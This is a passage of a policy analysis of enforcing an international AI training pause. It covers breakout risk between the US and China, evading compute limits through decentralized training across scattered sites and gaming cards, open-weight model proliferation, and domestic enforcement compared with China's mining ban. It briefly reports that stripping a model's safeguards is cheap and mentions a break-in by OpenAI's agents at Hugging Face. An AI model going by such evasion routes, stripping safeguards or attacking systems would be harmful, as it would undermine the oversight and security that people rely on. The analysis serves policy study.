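Everything so far assumes that the two founders are on the same side. If one of them openly broke the agreement, the other parties would have very little time to respond. By the earlier estimates of each country's chip stock, the United States could perform 10^27 FLOP in about eight days by running a tenth of its chips at 40% of peak speed, and China could do the same in about two months. Breakout would take longer in practice because linking so many chips for a single run would be difficult, but sanctions take years to work.

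MIRI's draft requires a departing state to hand over or disable its chip clusters and advanced chipmaking machines. It is hard to imagine either country doing this. No other party could force it to, because both have nuclear weapons that can reach any attacker. Even much weaker arsenals have protected their owners. In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out Moscow, without success, about stopping China's nuclear programme, possibly by force. In 1969 Soviet officials hinted at an attack on China's nuclear sites but didn't carry it out, even though China had only a few bombs and no missile that could reach Moscow.

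The remaining parties would have some economic leverage over a state that left, though it is uneven. If China left, the United States and its allies could cut it off from foreign chips and chipmaking machines, which they largely do already. If the United States left, China could withhold the rare-earth metals that American industry needs, as it began to do in 2025, and could threaten the supply of chips from Taiwan. These measures would hurt future production much more than they would affect chips already installed. Smaller members could do less, and many rely on the United States or China for protection.

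Covert sabotage is the most realistic way to interfere with a great power's project. It is deniable, it need not kill anyone, and both countries have the hackers to attempt it. A few spoiled training runs might delay the violator by weeks or months, long enough for talks or for the other side to restart its own programme. The prospect of the other side restarting is probably the main thing that would keep either founder in the agreement. The main consequence for a government that leaves is a renewed race, rather than punishment, and it may lose that race or the race may end with nobody in control.

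The parties could improve the odds, but they would have to act before a breach, while both founders still wanted the deal. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, which would let several countries shut down a data centre together. Plan A would keep each side's data centres exposed to the other's attack for the same reason. Governments could also keep fewer chips running, so that a violator would have to build more computing capacity before it could race. Each measure would require a great power to give its main rival leverage over machines that its own economy depends on.

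## Whether private groups could train large models on scattered computers

A private group would struggle to fill a building with AI chips unnoticed, so it might instead connect many smaller machines in different places over the internet. Several start-ups already openly train models this way, and their runs have come within a factor of about two of the highest limit in MIRI's draft.

### What gaming cards can do

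The most powerful AI hardware in most homes is a graphics card for video games. The RTX 5090, which Nvidia launched in 2025 as its top gaming card, has a peak speed of about 2 × 10^14 operations per second, according to Nvidia's specifications, or about a fifth of an H100's. Running non-stop at 40% of that peak, it would perform about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. The owner would need four years to reach 10^22 FLOP, where MIRI's draft begins to require approval, and 400 years to reach the ban at 10^24.

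The card also has only 32 gigabytes of memory. Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes per weight, so the card could train a model of up to roughly 2 billion weights, which is small enough to run on a phone.

Four such cards would perform more than 10^22 FLOP within a year without giving inspectors a reason to visit, but the resulting model would be weak. INTELLECT-1, which a start-up trained in 2024 with about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, performs roughly as well as a coding model with 1.5 billion weights from the same period, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

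A rich buyer could try to compensate for slower cards by buying more of them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, simulated this for China, where American export controls restrict data-centre chips but largely exempt gaming cards. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* estimates that a well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands of cards over ten years, perhaps millions, and that better enforcement would cut the number to about a third. High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips and offer three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. In large training runs, though, IAPS expected data-centre chips to be about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and five times as fast by 2035.

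Such a stockpile could quickly reproduce GPT-4, and within five years it could supply the compute that IAPS then expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5. It would still provide at most a fifth of the compute that IAPS forecast from China's own AI chips. IAPS considers its most extreme scenario, in which China buys on a massive scale and nobody tightens the rules, an implausible upper bound.

The stockpile looks more worrying when measured against MIRI's limits. Running at 40% of peak performance, 100,000 RTX 5090s would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 35 hours. If poor connections wasted nine-tenths of their work, they would take about two weeks. But they would draw nearly 60 megawatts, so their owner would have as much trouble hiding them as a government would have hiding a secret data centre.

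Negotiators would have to decide whether gaming cards count as AI chips. IAPS knew of no technical definition that chip designers couldn't get around, and recommended that the United States keep its current test for now, which is whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres. That test suits export controls, which target sales, better than it would suit an agreement that has to cover what people do with a card after they buy it.

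### Why training needs fast links

Chips that train a model together have to share their corrections to its weights. In the simplest arrangement, each machine holds a full copy of the model and works through its own share of the text. The machines then average their corrections before taking the next step. Averaging is quick inside a data centre because the links between chips are thousands of times faster than a home connection.

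Epoch AI calculated how long the same approach would take over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, took about 235,000 updates to train. Over those connections each update would take eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years.

The main remedy is to have each machine take many training steps alone before the machines combine their results. "DiLoCo: Distributed Low-Communication Training of Language Models" (2023) introduced one such method and found that machines could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. In the DeepSeek example, that alone would cut 5,000 years to about ten. Developers can save more time by sending fewer or less precise numbers, and by letting the machines keep calculating while the data travels. Some also divide the model, so that a machine with too little memory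 to hold all of it can work on a few layers.

These methods waste some compute because when groups of machines work separately, their copies of the model diverge, and more so as the number of groups grows. Going from one group to eight does as much harm as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as a data centre to get the same result. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, since nobody has tried a run that large.

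Experts have become more optimistic about the engineering of decentralized training. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil thought it almost impossible to train a frontier model across ordinary computers. At the time, the largest well-known run of this kind had trained a model with 10 billion weights. Epoch AI's review at the end of 2025 concluded that slow connections were unlikely to be the limiting factor soon, and that the difficulty would be assembling enough chips.

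Reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training in which a model learns from its own best answers, is easier to spread across scattered computers than ordinary training. Most of the work is generating answers, and the machines doing it can use a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they need updates less often. For INTELLECT-2, the start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to post-train an existing model with 32 billion weights. The machines that generated answers did four times as much computing as those that adjusted the weights. The company trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster, which suggests that scattered machines are still less convenient for anyone who can get a cluster. Erdil told Transformer that researchers didn't yet understand this kind of training well enough to say how far it would weaken monitoring.

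### The runs so far

Volunteers have trained models together since at least 2021. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an early run in which volunteers using consumer hardware took 22 days to finish a job that would have taken a standard eight-chip server more than three months. Later runs have been much larger.

| Run | Weights | Compute (FLOP) | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved participants with up to 112 H100s |
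| Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion | about 3 × 10^23 | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Open to all, about 20 participants at a time |
| Pluralis-8B, May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 3 × 10^22 | Open to all with a suitable card, about 60 at a time, plus the organiser |

All four would have needed approval under MIRI's draft, but none would have exceeded its upper limit of 10^24 FLOP. The largest, Covenant-72B, used a little under half of that. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants trained separately for 20 minutes, exchanged heavily compressed results over ordinary internet links in about 70 seconds, then repeated the cycle. They therefore spent about 94% of their time computing, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1. At least 70 participants contributed at some point. The paper's figures imply that the run took at least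 eleven weeks, and that the same network would have passed 10^24 FLOP after about half a year of uninterrupted training.

Training on scattered computers evidently produces a normal model, but one that is a few years out of date. On standard tests, Covenant-72B did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it on nearly twice as much text. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, judged that users would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

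For the largest open training run, Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. A B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so eight of them slightly exceed MIRI's limit for an unmonitored cluster. Every full participant would therefore have been breaking the agreement's hardware rule before training began.

Pluralis-8B is a better test of what ordinary owners can do. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the start-up Pluralis Research accepted mostly gaming graphics cards, partly to test its system under the hardest conditions. Over 40 days, 330 machines took part, joining 669 times and leaving 607 times, counting each return. The model still learned almost as well as a comparison model trained in a data centre. For each unit of computing power, the network processed 63% as much text as a cluster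 of H100s would have.

Pluralis's network was small. The machines working at any one time had a combined rated capacity of about 40 H100s, and Pluralis itself supplied at least 30% of that. The network passed 10^22 FLOP after about 13 days, but at that pace it would have needed three and a half years to reach 10^24. More participants would have helped only up to a point. Pluralis chose not to add machines to the slowest part of the network because the copies of the model would have drifted further apart, and the slower learning would have outweighed the extra speed.

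A company may have trained a bigger model than Covenant-72B. 0G Labs (2026) says it trained one with 107 billion weights in July 2025, using technology developed with China Mobile, but its announcement gives no figure for compute. Training that model would have taken more compute than training Covenant-72B only if it used at least 740 billion fragments of text. 0G Labs has since begun to retrain the model in public.

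### The distance from the frontier and from the limit

Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest training runs on scattered computers had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year, while the compute used in frontier training was growing about fivefold a year. At the end of 2025, the largest scattered runs used about a thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4, which xAI trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If both trends continued, scattered training would catch up with frontier training in about five and a half years.

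Epoch AI doubts that training on scattered computers will catch up with the largest training runs this decade, because someone would have to supply the chips. It compares two earlier networks. Folding@home, which simulated proteins on volunteers' computers, reached about 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak. An AI network of that size could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, comparable to the computation used to train GPT-4. Bitcoin's network, whose miners earn money from it, contains about $30 billion of equipment. The same sum spent on AI equipment could support a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

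Growth seems to have slowed in 2026. Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs of 2025 used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and Covenant-72B falls within that range. A 20-fold increase would have produced a run of around 10^25 FLOP by now, but no published run is close to that size.

Private groups could exceed an agreement's fixed limit much more easily than they could catch up with the frontier and compete with leading companies. Covenant-72B's training run was 1,000 times smaller than Grok 4's, but only two times smaller than the largest run MIRI's draft would allow. At the old growth rate, runs like it would double in size in about three months. A volunteer network as powerful as Folding@home would pass the limit after about five days of training.

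*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if scattered training keeps scaling up, large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. Most computers are too slow to matter, as the gaming-card arithmetic shows, so an agreement has to control only the small share that are fast enough. Mueller, a sceptic whose view the paper reports, therefore goes too far in arguing that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. But his objection gets stronger as the limit gets lower, because more machines are then fast enough to matter.

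### One owner or a crowd

Two very different groups could use these methods. One is a single organisation with several sites. Large AI companies already do this legally, because no single place can supply enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt network of linked sites that could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days.

An owner on that scale pays for everything itself and is easy to identify. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even across all their sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and laying thick fibre-optic links between their sites involves construction that is easy to notice. Cloud companies also know which customers rent large amounts of compute.

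This is convincing for frontier training but much less so for a run just above 10^24 FLOP. The chips for a 90-day run of that size cost only about $10 million, which thousands of companies and many rich individuals could afford. With the slower methods of synchronising, they wouldn't need special cables between their sites. Their main problem would be getting chips that don't appear in the register.

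The other group is a crowd whose members buy their own machines and pay for their own electricity. An RTX 5090 running all year uses about 5,000 kilowatt-hours, which costs $750 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Some people would pay that for a cause or a hobby, but the Covenant-72B network also rewarded its participants through Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network. Those rewards would be a weak point under a ban, because participants would want to turn the currency into money they could spend, and the exchanges that do this are businesses that could lose their licences.

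Training projects that use scattered computers also have organisers. Pluralis ran the first and last parts of its model on its own machines, decided which participants could join, and could bar a participant by refusing to renew its digital pass. Bittensor advertises that it has no central control, yet Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, left it in April 2026, complaining that the co-founder Jacob Steeves had far more power than outsiders realised. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* reports that Covenant AI said its rewards had been suspended, but found no independent confirmation of the accusations. If the accusations are true, a court that wanted to disrupt the network would have known to summon Steeves.

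Removing the organisers might not be enough, because Pluralis has published its software and others could start again. But an investigator with one suitable card could join a network that accepts strangers, see which machines their own machine was exchanging data with and trace the owners. Investigators might also try to spoil the model by submitting bad corrections, though organisers already guard against this. In the Covenant-72B run, for example, a checking program tested whether a participant's corrections improved the model before accepting them.

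A secret group could exclude strangers, but it would then have trouble growing. Pluralis advertised openly, broke no law, and still attracted only 612 would-be participants, counted by internet address. Folding@home could appeal to anyone who wanted to help medical research. The organisers of an illegal training run would have to find and trust thousands of people willing to risk prosecution.

### The memory limit

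MIRI worried more about a wealthy evader with several small sites than about the crowd. In a study for MIRI, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) found that sites below the proposed registration size could together exceed every existing or proposed training threshold, though the cost rises steeply with the scale of the run.

MIRI's draft agreement forbids training large models on scattered computers, because its definition of a cluster includes any chips that work together over a network, wherever they are. But an inspector who found one small site would see a legal amount of hardware, and the owner could deny that the site was part of a larger cluster.

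In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* announced an amendment under which a cluster needs registration if it has more computing power than sixteen H100s or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Memory determines how large a model the chips at a site can hold. MIRI estimates that the new rule nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and forces the evader to use five times as many sites.

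Doubling the cost would not discourage a very rich evader, so most of the benefit must come from the extra sites. The table shows the chance that at least one site is exposed, assuming that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposure in a given year, independently of the others.

| Sites before the amendment | Chance of exposure in a year | Sites after | Chance of exposure in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
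| 10 | 1% | 50 | 5% |
| 100 | 10% | 500 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5,000 | 99% |

The probabilities are invented, and real sites would share staff and suppliers, so finding one could lead to the others. But the amendment should still make a huge secret project nearly hopeless and leave a small one fairly safe.

MIRI concludes that an evader would be highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret. It assumes a frontier-scale project with tens of thousands of sites, where any technician might inform the authorities, and a world where governments have already collected most of the chips. The conclusion seems sound for a project of that size, but we can infer little from it about a run at two or three times the limit. MIRI's cost figures come from a simulator that extends published experiments to scales nobody has tried, so the factor of five could be much too high or too low.

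The new rule would also affect some harmless owners. If gaming cards count as AI chips, the old limit on computing power would have allowed about 75 RTX 5090s, while the new limit of 1,280 gigabytes equals the memory of 40. An animation studio or a large gaming café might have 40 in one building. Its owner would have to register them and move them into a monitored facility, or ask for an exemption.

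### Which evaders are left

Hobbyists could easily break the rules on smaller training runs. A few people with good gaming graphics cards could pass 10^22 FLOP without permission, and governments would probably never find out. Governments could ignore most of these violations with little risk, because models trained with several times that much compute are weak and already freely available.

A private group that evaded the agreement to train a model above 10^24 FLOP would probably be an organisation with at least a few million dollars, a small number of trusted engineers and a source of unregistered chips. The funder could be a criminal group or a rich believer in AI rather than a technology company, and scattered sites would make each part of the project look ordinary. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would be much harder, because the group would need tens of thousands of unregistered chips and would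 have to hide far more sites and keep far more staff quiet.

How much damage it could do between those two figures depends on how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. Today, a training run at twice MIRI's limit would produce a model weaker than many that anyone can download. The gap would become serious if better training methods let somebody build a dangerous model with so little compute.

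## What people could do with models already released

A private group that can't train a strong model can download one instead. The agreement would do little to prevent this, because its rules apply mainly to training and to large collections of chips, and running a published model needs neither.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A published model is a set of files. For use on small machines, people usually compress the weights to four bits each, which Epoch AI puts at about 0.54 bytes per weight once overheads are included. That gives these approximate sizes for some leading open-weight models of late 2026:

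| Model | Maker | Weights | Compressed size | Time to copy at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 1.5 TB | 3.4 hours |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | 320 billion | 170 GB | 23 minutes |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Alibaba | 125 billion | 68 GB | 9 minutes |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 27 billion | 15 GB | 2 minutes |

All three makers are Chinese. The smallest model's weights would fit on a cheap memory stick. The figure for Kimi K3's weights comes from Moonshot AI's web page for the model, *Kimi K3*, and the figures for the next two models come from *Artifacts Hub*, Interconnects' tracker of open models.

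Interconnects had counted 761,400 downloads of GLM-5.3-Flash and 433,000 of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next by September, within weeks of their release. Alibaba says people downloaded its whole Qwen family of models more than 3 billion times in six months, compared with 418 million downloads of Google's models and 227 million of Meta's in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, counted only 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026. That count leaves out other sites, including Alibaba's own.

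A download is a request for certain files, and one user or automated tool can make many, as Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* explains. These figures therefore don't show how many people downloaded the models. Tiny models, those with fewer than a billion weights, account for 83% of all downloads in Hugging Face's history, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026).

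Even by a low estimate, too many copies of GLM-5.3-Flash exist for a recall to work. If only one in a thousand downloads left a separate, lasting copy, there would be about 760 copies. If governments recovered 99% of them, seven or eight would remain, and a single copy is enough to put the model back online.

Governments could order Hugging Face to take down the model files, which would stop many casual newcomers from getting them. They could also stop further releases, since the companies that publish large models are few and well known. So far they have mostly not tried. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that the US government debated a ban on open weights this summer and decided against it. China might limit foreigners' access to its strongest models, but that would not affect the copies already abroad.

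### How far released models trail the best ones

Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. It combined many tests into a single capability score. For each day, it compared the best open model available with earlier leading models, and measured the lag from the most recent date when the leading model was not clearly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated them from many random resamples of the test results, and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. When it required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months.

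For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

Measurements of particular skills mostly show a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two such measurements from this autumn. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, provides another by comparing models on hacking tasks. Hugging Face's autumn report gives the shortest lag, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026).

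| What was compared | Lag of the best open models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Understanding photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| A composite ranking, November 2026 | 2–5 months | 凤凰网 |

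The true gap may be larger. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their strongest models. A lag of a few months can also hide a big difference in ability when progress comes in jumps. In two closed models from April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability, and it warned that its figures don't predict whether open models will match them. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, the best open model in the October comparison, in early September. A lag of six or seven months would put it level with closed models from February or March, just before the jump.

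Models that fit on one home computer are further behind. Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on a single top gaming card, costing under $2,500, with the best models of any kind. Judging by straight lines fitted to each group's scores over time, the lag was 6 to 7 months on three measures and 12 months on a fourth, which is based on users' preferences between answers. This measurement, Epoch's latest for home hardware, dates from August 2025. If the lag has not changed, a gaming card can now run a model about as good as the best models of December 2025 to June 2026.

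That is probably too generous for long tasks. An RTX 5090 has about 30 gigabytes of usable memory. Epoch AI set aside about 9 gigabytes for the text the model is working on and for other software, which left room for around 40 billion weights. But models that reason at length need about 15 gigabytes for the text alone, which lowers the limit to about 25 billion weights. Small models are also more likely to be tuned to particular tests. In September 2026, Mozilla found that on a widely used index of AI ability, the best open model that runs on a single server was 10 points below the leader, and the best that runs on a single chip was 23 points below.

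A freeze would stop open models from catching up with recent frontier models. They keep getting closer now because companies keep training new ones, almost always with more than the 10^24 FLOP that MIRI's draft would allow. Once that training stopped, the models in private hands would stay roughly as capable as they were on the day of signing, unless somebody leaked or published the weights of a closed model.

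### What an owner could do, and what the drafts allow

The simplest option is to run a downloaded model, which works without an internet connection. The developer does not see the questions, and no one but the user can switch the model off or change it. MIRI's draft permits running models on any cluster of up to sixteen H100-equivalents. Plan A focuses on large data centres, so a home computer would fall outside its main controls too.

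The 1,280-gigabyte memory limit in MIRI's amendment would unintentionally restrict the use of the very largest released models. Kimi K3 takes up about 1,500 gigabytes even when compressed, so a private owner could legally keep the file but could not load all of it onto unregistered chips. Workarounds such as compressing the weights further or keeping some of them in ordinary memory would make the model worse or much slower. Control of the chips would therefore give governments some control over the use of models this large. It would not give them the same control over GLM-5.3-Flash, which fits on three H100s.

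Owners can also adapt a model by training it a little more on examples of the work they want it to do. Hugging Face lists more than 170,000 models that people have built from Qwen, and Constellation Research quotes its estimate that 180 to 210 new ones appeared each day in the first seven months of 2026. Some are only compressed copies, but many have had further training. Training a model with 27 billion weights on 10 million fragments of text, the equivalent of about 75 long books, takes 6 × 27 billion × 10 million, or 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP, which sixteen H100s would finish in about four minutes. MIRI's draft starts to require approval at 6,000 times that amount, and it would monitor or forbid only much heavier post-training.

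The same freedom lets owners remove a model's safeguards, which is cheap to do.

A model becomes more useful when its owner connects it to tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's files, and lets it work through a task by itself. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and office tasks that made Anthropic's closed models a commercial success. Both solved 69% of the problems in one software engineering test, 凤凰网 reports. They are less reliable on longer work. AISI tested GLM-5.2, the version before GLM-5.3, by having it attack a simulated company network that nobody was defending. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Up to step 11, GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading closed model from February, but then it stalled.

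MIRI's draft doesn't stop anyone from connecting an existing model to tools. Its research rules might apply to someone who invented a way to do this that made general-purpose models much stronger. The authorities could act if the inventor published the method, but they would have little chance of noticing a method kept on a private computer.

Finally, an owner can run many copies at once. Producing one fragment of text takes about two FLOP for each weight the model uses, and GLM-5.3-Flash uses only 18 billion of its weights at a time. If sixteen H100s ran at 10% of their peak speed, which allows for the inefficiency of generating text, they would produce about 44,000 fragments a second, enough for nearly 900 copies each writing some 35 words a second. Long tasks would reduce the number of copies because each needs memory for its own text, but a legal, unmonitored cluster could still do the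 routine writing of a large office. Running many thousands of copies would require a monitored data centre. The draft would allow that too, if inspectors could confirm that the chips were only running existing models.

### What a ban on private use would take

Governments could fairly easily restrict the use of open models on rented chips, because those chips would already be in monitored data centres. Restricting their use on private machines would be harder.

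An evader needs hundreds of AI chips to pass MIRI's top training limit within a few months, so the police can concentrate on the fairly small number of people who could get them. Running a released model requires only a gaming computer, which uses no more power for this than for a game, so there is no unusual purchase, building or electricity bill to investigate. The evidence is a file, which may be encrypted, and to find it the police would have to search people's homes or put monitoring software on every computer fast enough to run the model.

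Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to do so even if it worked. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) expect privacy objections even to a much milder scheme, in which chips report only how much training they have done. They recall that in 2016 Apple refused to help the FBI unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone. A ban on running models would require access to millions of devices owned by people who were not suspected of anything.

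Banning possession of released models would also make many people offenders. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of software developers used open models. Farmers in East Africa identify diseases in cassava leaves with a small open model that runs on a phone without a signal. A law could exempt harmless models like that one, but police would still have to inspect a device to find out which model was on it.

### Whether old models would defeat the agreement

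If the agreement is meant to prevent AI more powerful than today's, old models in private hands are mostly tolerable, because running them for longer doesn't make them superintelligent. They matter mainly as research tools that could help somebody find cheaper ways to train a stronger model.

This holds only if governments sign the agreement before anyone publishes a model that is catastrophic to run. Openly available models currently match the best closed models after about six months, so a six-month delay in negotiations could affect which abilities stay available to everyone permanently.

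Some people would want the agreement to reduce the harm AI does now. Scher and colleagues say that a halt would also help against mass unemployment and the misuse of powerful AI. That is plausible for models nobody has trained yet, but the agreement would come too late for those already released. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Criminals who have the weights could still do this under any of the drafts.

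Defenders would gain something from a freeze, because attackers' models would stop improving through new training while software companies kept fixing flaws. Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article, Papadatos, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Even under a freeze, poorly run organisations would probably stay exposed for years.

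Job losses would continue as well, since MIRI's draft deliberately lets companies keep using the models they already have. A government that wanted to prevent them would have to regulate employers. That would be much easier than policing private computers, because employers have addresses, payrolls and tax returns, and labour inspectors already visit them.

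## How governments would enforce a ban on their own citizens

Police could not find every downloaded model, but they would have a better chance of finding the chips needed to train a stronger one. MIRI's draft agreement would require each participating government to locate the large clusters on its own territory and to have an agency keep in touch with AI researchers and punish those who break the rules.

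### From the register to the courtroom

Governments would start by registering large clusters of chips. Anyone with more than sixteen H100-equivalents in one cluster would have to declare them, and the government would give the international technical body the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, updated every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. Scher and colleagues decided against registering single chips, so governments would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to notice when somebody collected enough unregistered chips to pass the threshold.

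Most of the other tools already exist in laws about something else.

| Tool | Whom it would catch | Whom it would miss | Existing law like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Companies, universities, careless owners | Owners who hid their chips beforehand | American registration of machine guns |
| Duties on sellers and cloud companies | Buyers of new chips, renters | Buyers of smuggled or second-hand chips | EU duty on shops to report suspicious purchases of explosive ingredients |
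| Financial tracing | Groups that pay through banks | Groups that already own chips or pay cash | Money-laundering laws |
| Power records | Big sites with no plausible cover | A few dozen chips, or a site inside a factory | Police use of electricity bills to find cannabis farms |
| Rewards for informants | Projects with many or unhappy staff | Loners and close-knit groups | American payments of 10–30% of the penalties for reporting securities fraud |
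| Inspections | Owners at known addresses | Sites nobody suspects | Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants |
| Penalties | People with careers and money to lose | True believers, people out of reach abroad | Prison terms in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 |

Cloud companies would be the easiest to recruit, since they already bill customers for computing time. In his 2023 order on AI, President Biden told them to check their customers' identities, mainly to find out whether foreigners were training models on American chips, as Bernabei and colleagues explain. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Payments would also leave a trail, even in cryptocurrency. China's Ministry of State Security says the public ledgers behind these currencies keep a full record of transactions, according to ABC Color's *Pekín asegura que las criptomonedas no son anónimas* (2026).

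Scher and colleagues rate eleven domestic enforcement tools by the size of chip cluster each could find. They rate power monitoring as only somewhat useful, even for clusters of 10,000 chips. They rate sales records, inspections and interviews well for clusters down to about 1,000 chips. Between 16 and 100 chips, they have more confidence in compulsory reporting, sting operations, watching the black market and offering to buy the chips. They think informants could help at any of these sizes, but that no government should rely on them. For a single H100, they list no useful tool and expect that governments would never register it.

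Under the timetable in the draft treaty's appendix, governments would find all clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. On the draft's assumptions, a hidden cluster of 900 chips would pass the top limit of 10^24 FLOP in 13 days, so its owner could break the limit seven times before day 100. The treaty text is stricter than the appendix and gives governments only 120 days to find every cluster.

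The draft requires penalties to be proportionate and severe enough to deter, but doesn't specify them. A footnote suggests that governments could treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. For ordinary owners, payment might work better than punishment. Governments could buy their chips, pay a little for broken ones, or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved their chips into a monitored building. Australia took a similar approach to guns in 1996 and 1997, when it banned several types and bought back about 650,000.

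### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

China has already tried to stop its citizens from running large numbers of power-hungry computers to mine Bitcoin. Miners compete to guess a number, and the winner receives new coins. Their chips can only make these guesses, but a mine otherwise resembles a small AI data centre. Analysts measure mining in exahashes per second (EH/s), and one EH/s is a billion billion guesses a second.

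Chinese miners once controlled more than 65% of the world's bitcoin mining power, according to ABC Color. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) shows that their share was already falling before the government acted. It was still about half when Beijing cracked down in the early summer of 2021, according to The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*. The world's total mining power fell from about 150 EH/s in January to 57 EH/s on 27 June. Many miners moved abroad, and by December the total had passed 190 EH/s.

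The best data on what happened inside China come from a University of Cambridge team, which collects location records from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the winnings. The pools reported no Chinese mining in July and August, then 30 EH/s in September, 22% of the world total. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) points out that nobody could have found or built so many hidden sites in a month. More probably, many miners had never stopped but had hidden their locations by routing their connections through foreign servers, and over time grew confident enough to use Chinese ones.

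| Date | China's share of world mining | Computing power (EH/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2021, before the ban | about 50% | about 75 |
| July–August 2021 | reported as 0% | reported as 0 |
| September 2021 | 22% | 30 |
| January 2022 | 21% | 40 |
| Late 2025 | 14% | 145 |
| Spring 2026 | 12% | 120 |
| Summer 2026 | 12% | 115 |

The figures from late 2025 onwards come from Hashrate Index, a mining data service. Its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) explains that the service combines pool records with data on machine sales and software use. The two series are therefore only roughly comparable, and both could be far from the true figures because illegal miners have good reason to mislead the people counting them.

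If the reported figures are accurate, the ban cut Chinese mining power by about half within a year. Five years later, illegal miners have more computing power than the legal industry had in early 2021, mostly because the machines have improved. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) ranks China third in the world in mining power, behind the United States and Russia.

The electricity the Chinese machines use is a better guide to what a government can overlook. In the spring, Philpot wrote that machines needing more than 25 joules per trillion guesses were losing money, while modern ones needed 14 to 17. If the Chinese machines average 15 to 25 joules, they draw 1.7 to 2.9 gigawatts. At 1.5 kilowatts for each H100 and its share of the servers, that much power would run 1.1 to 1.9 million H100s.

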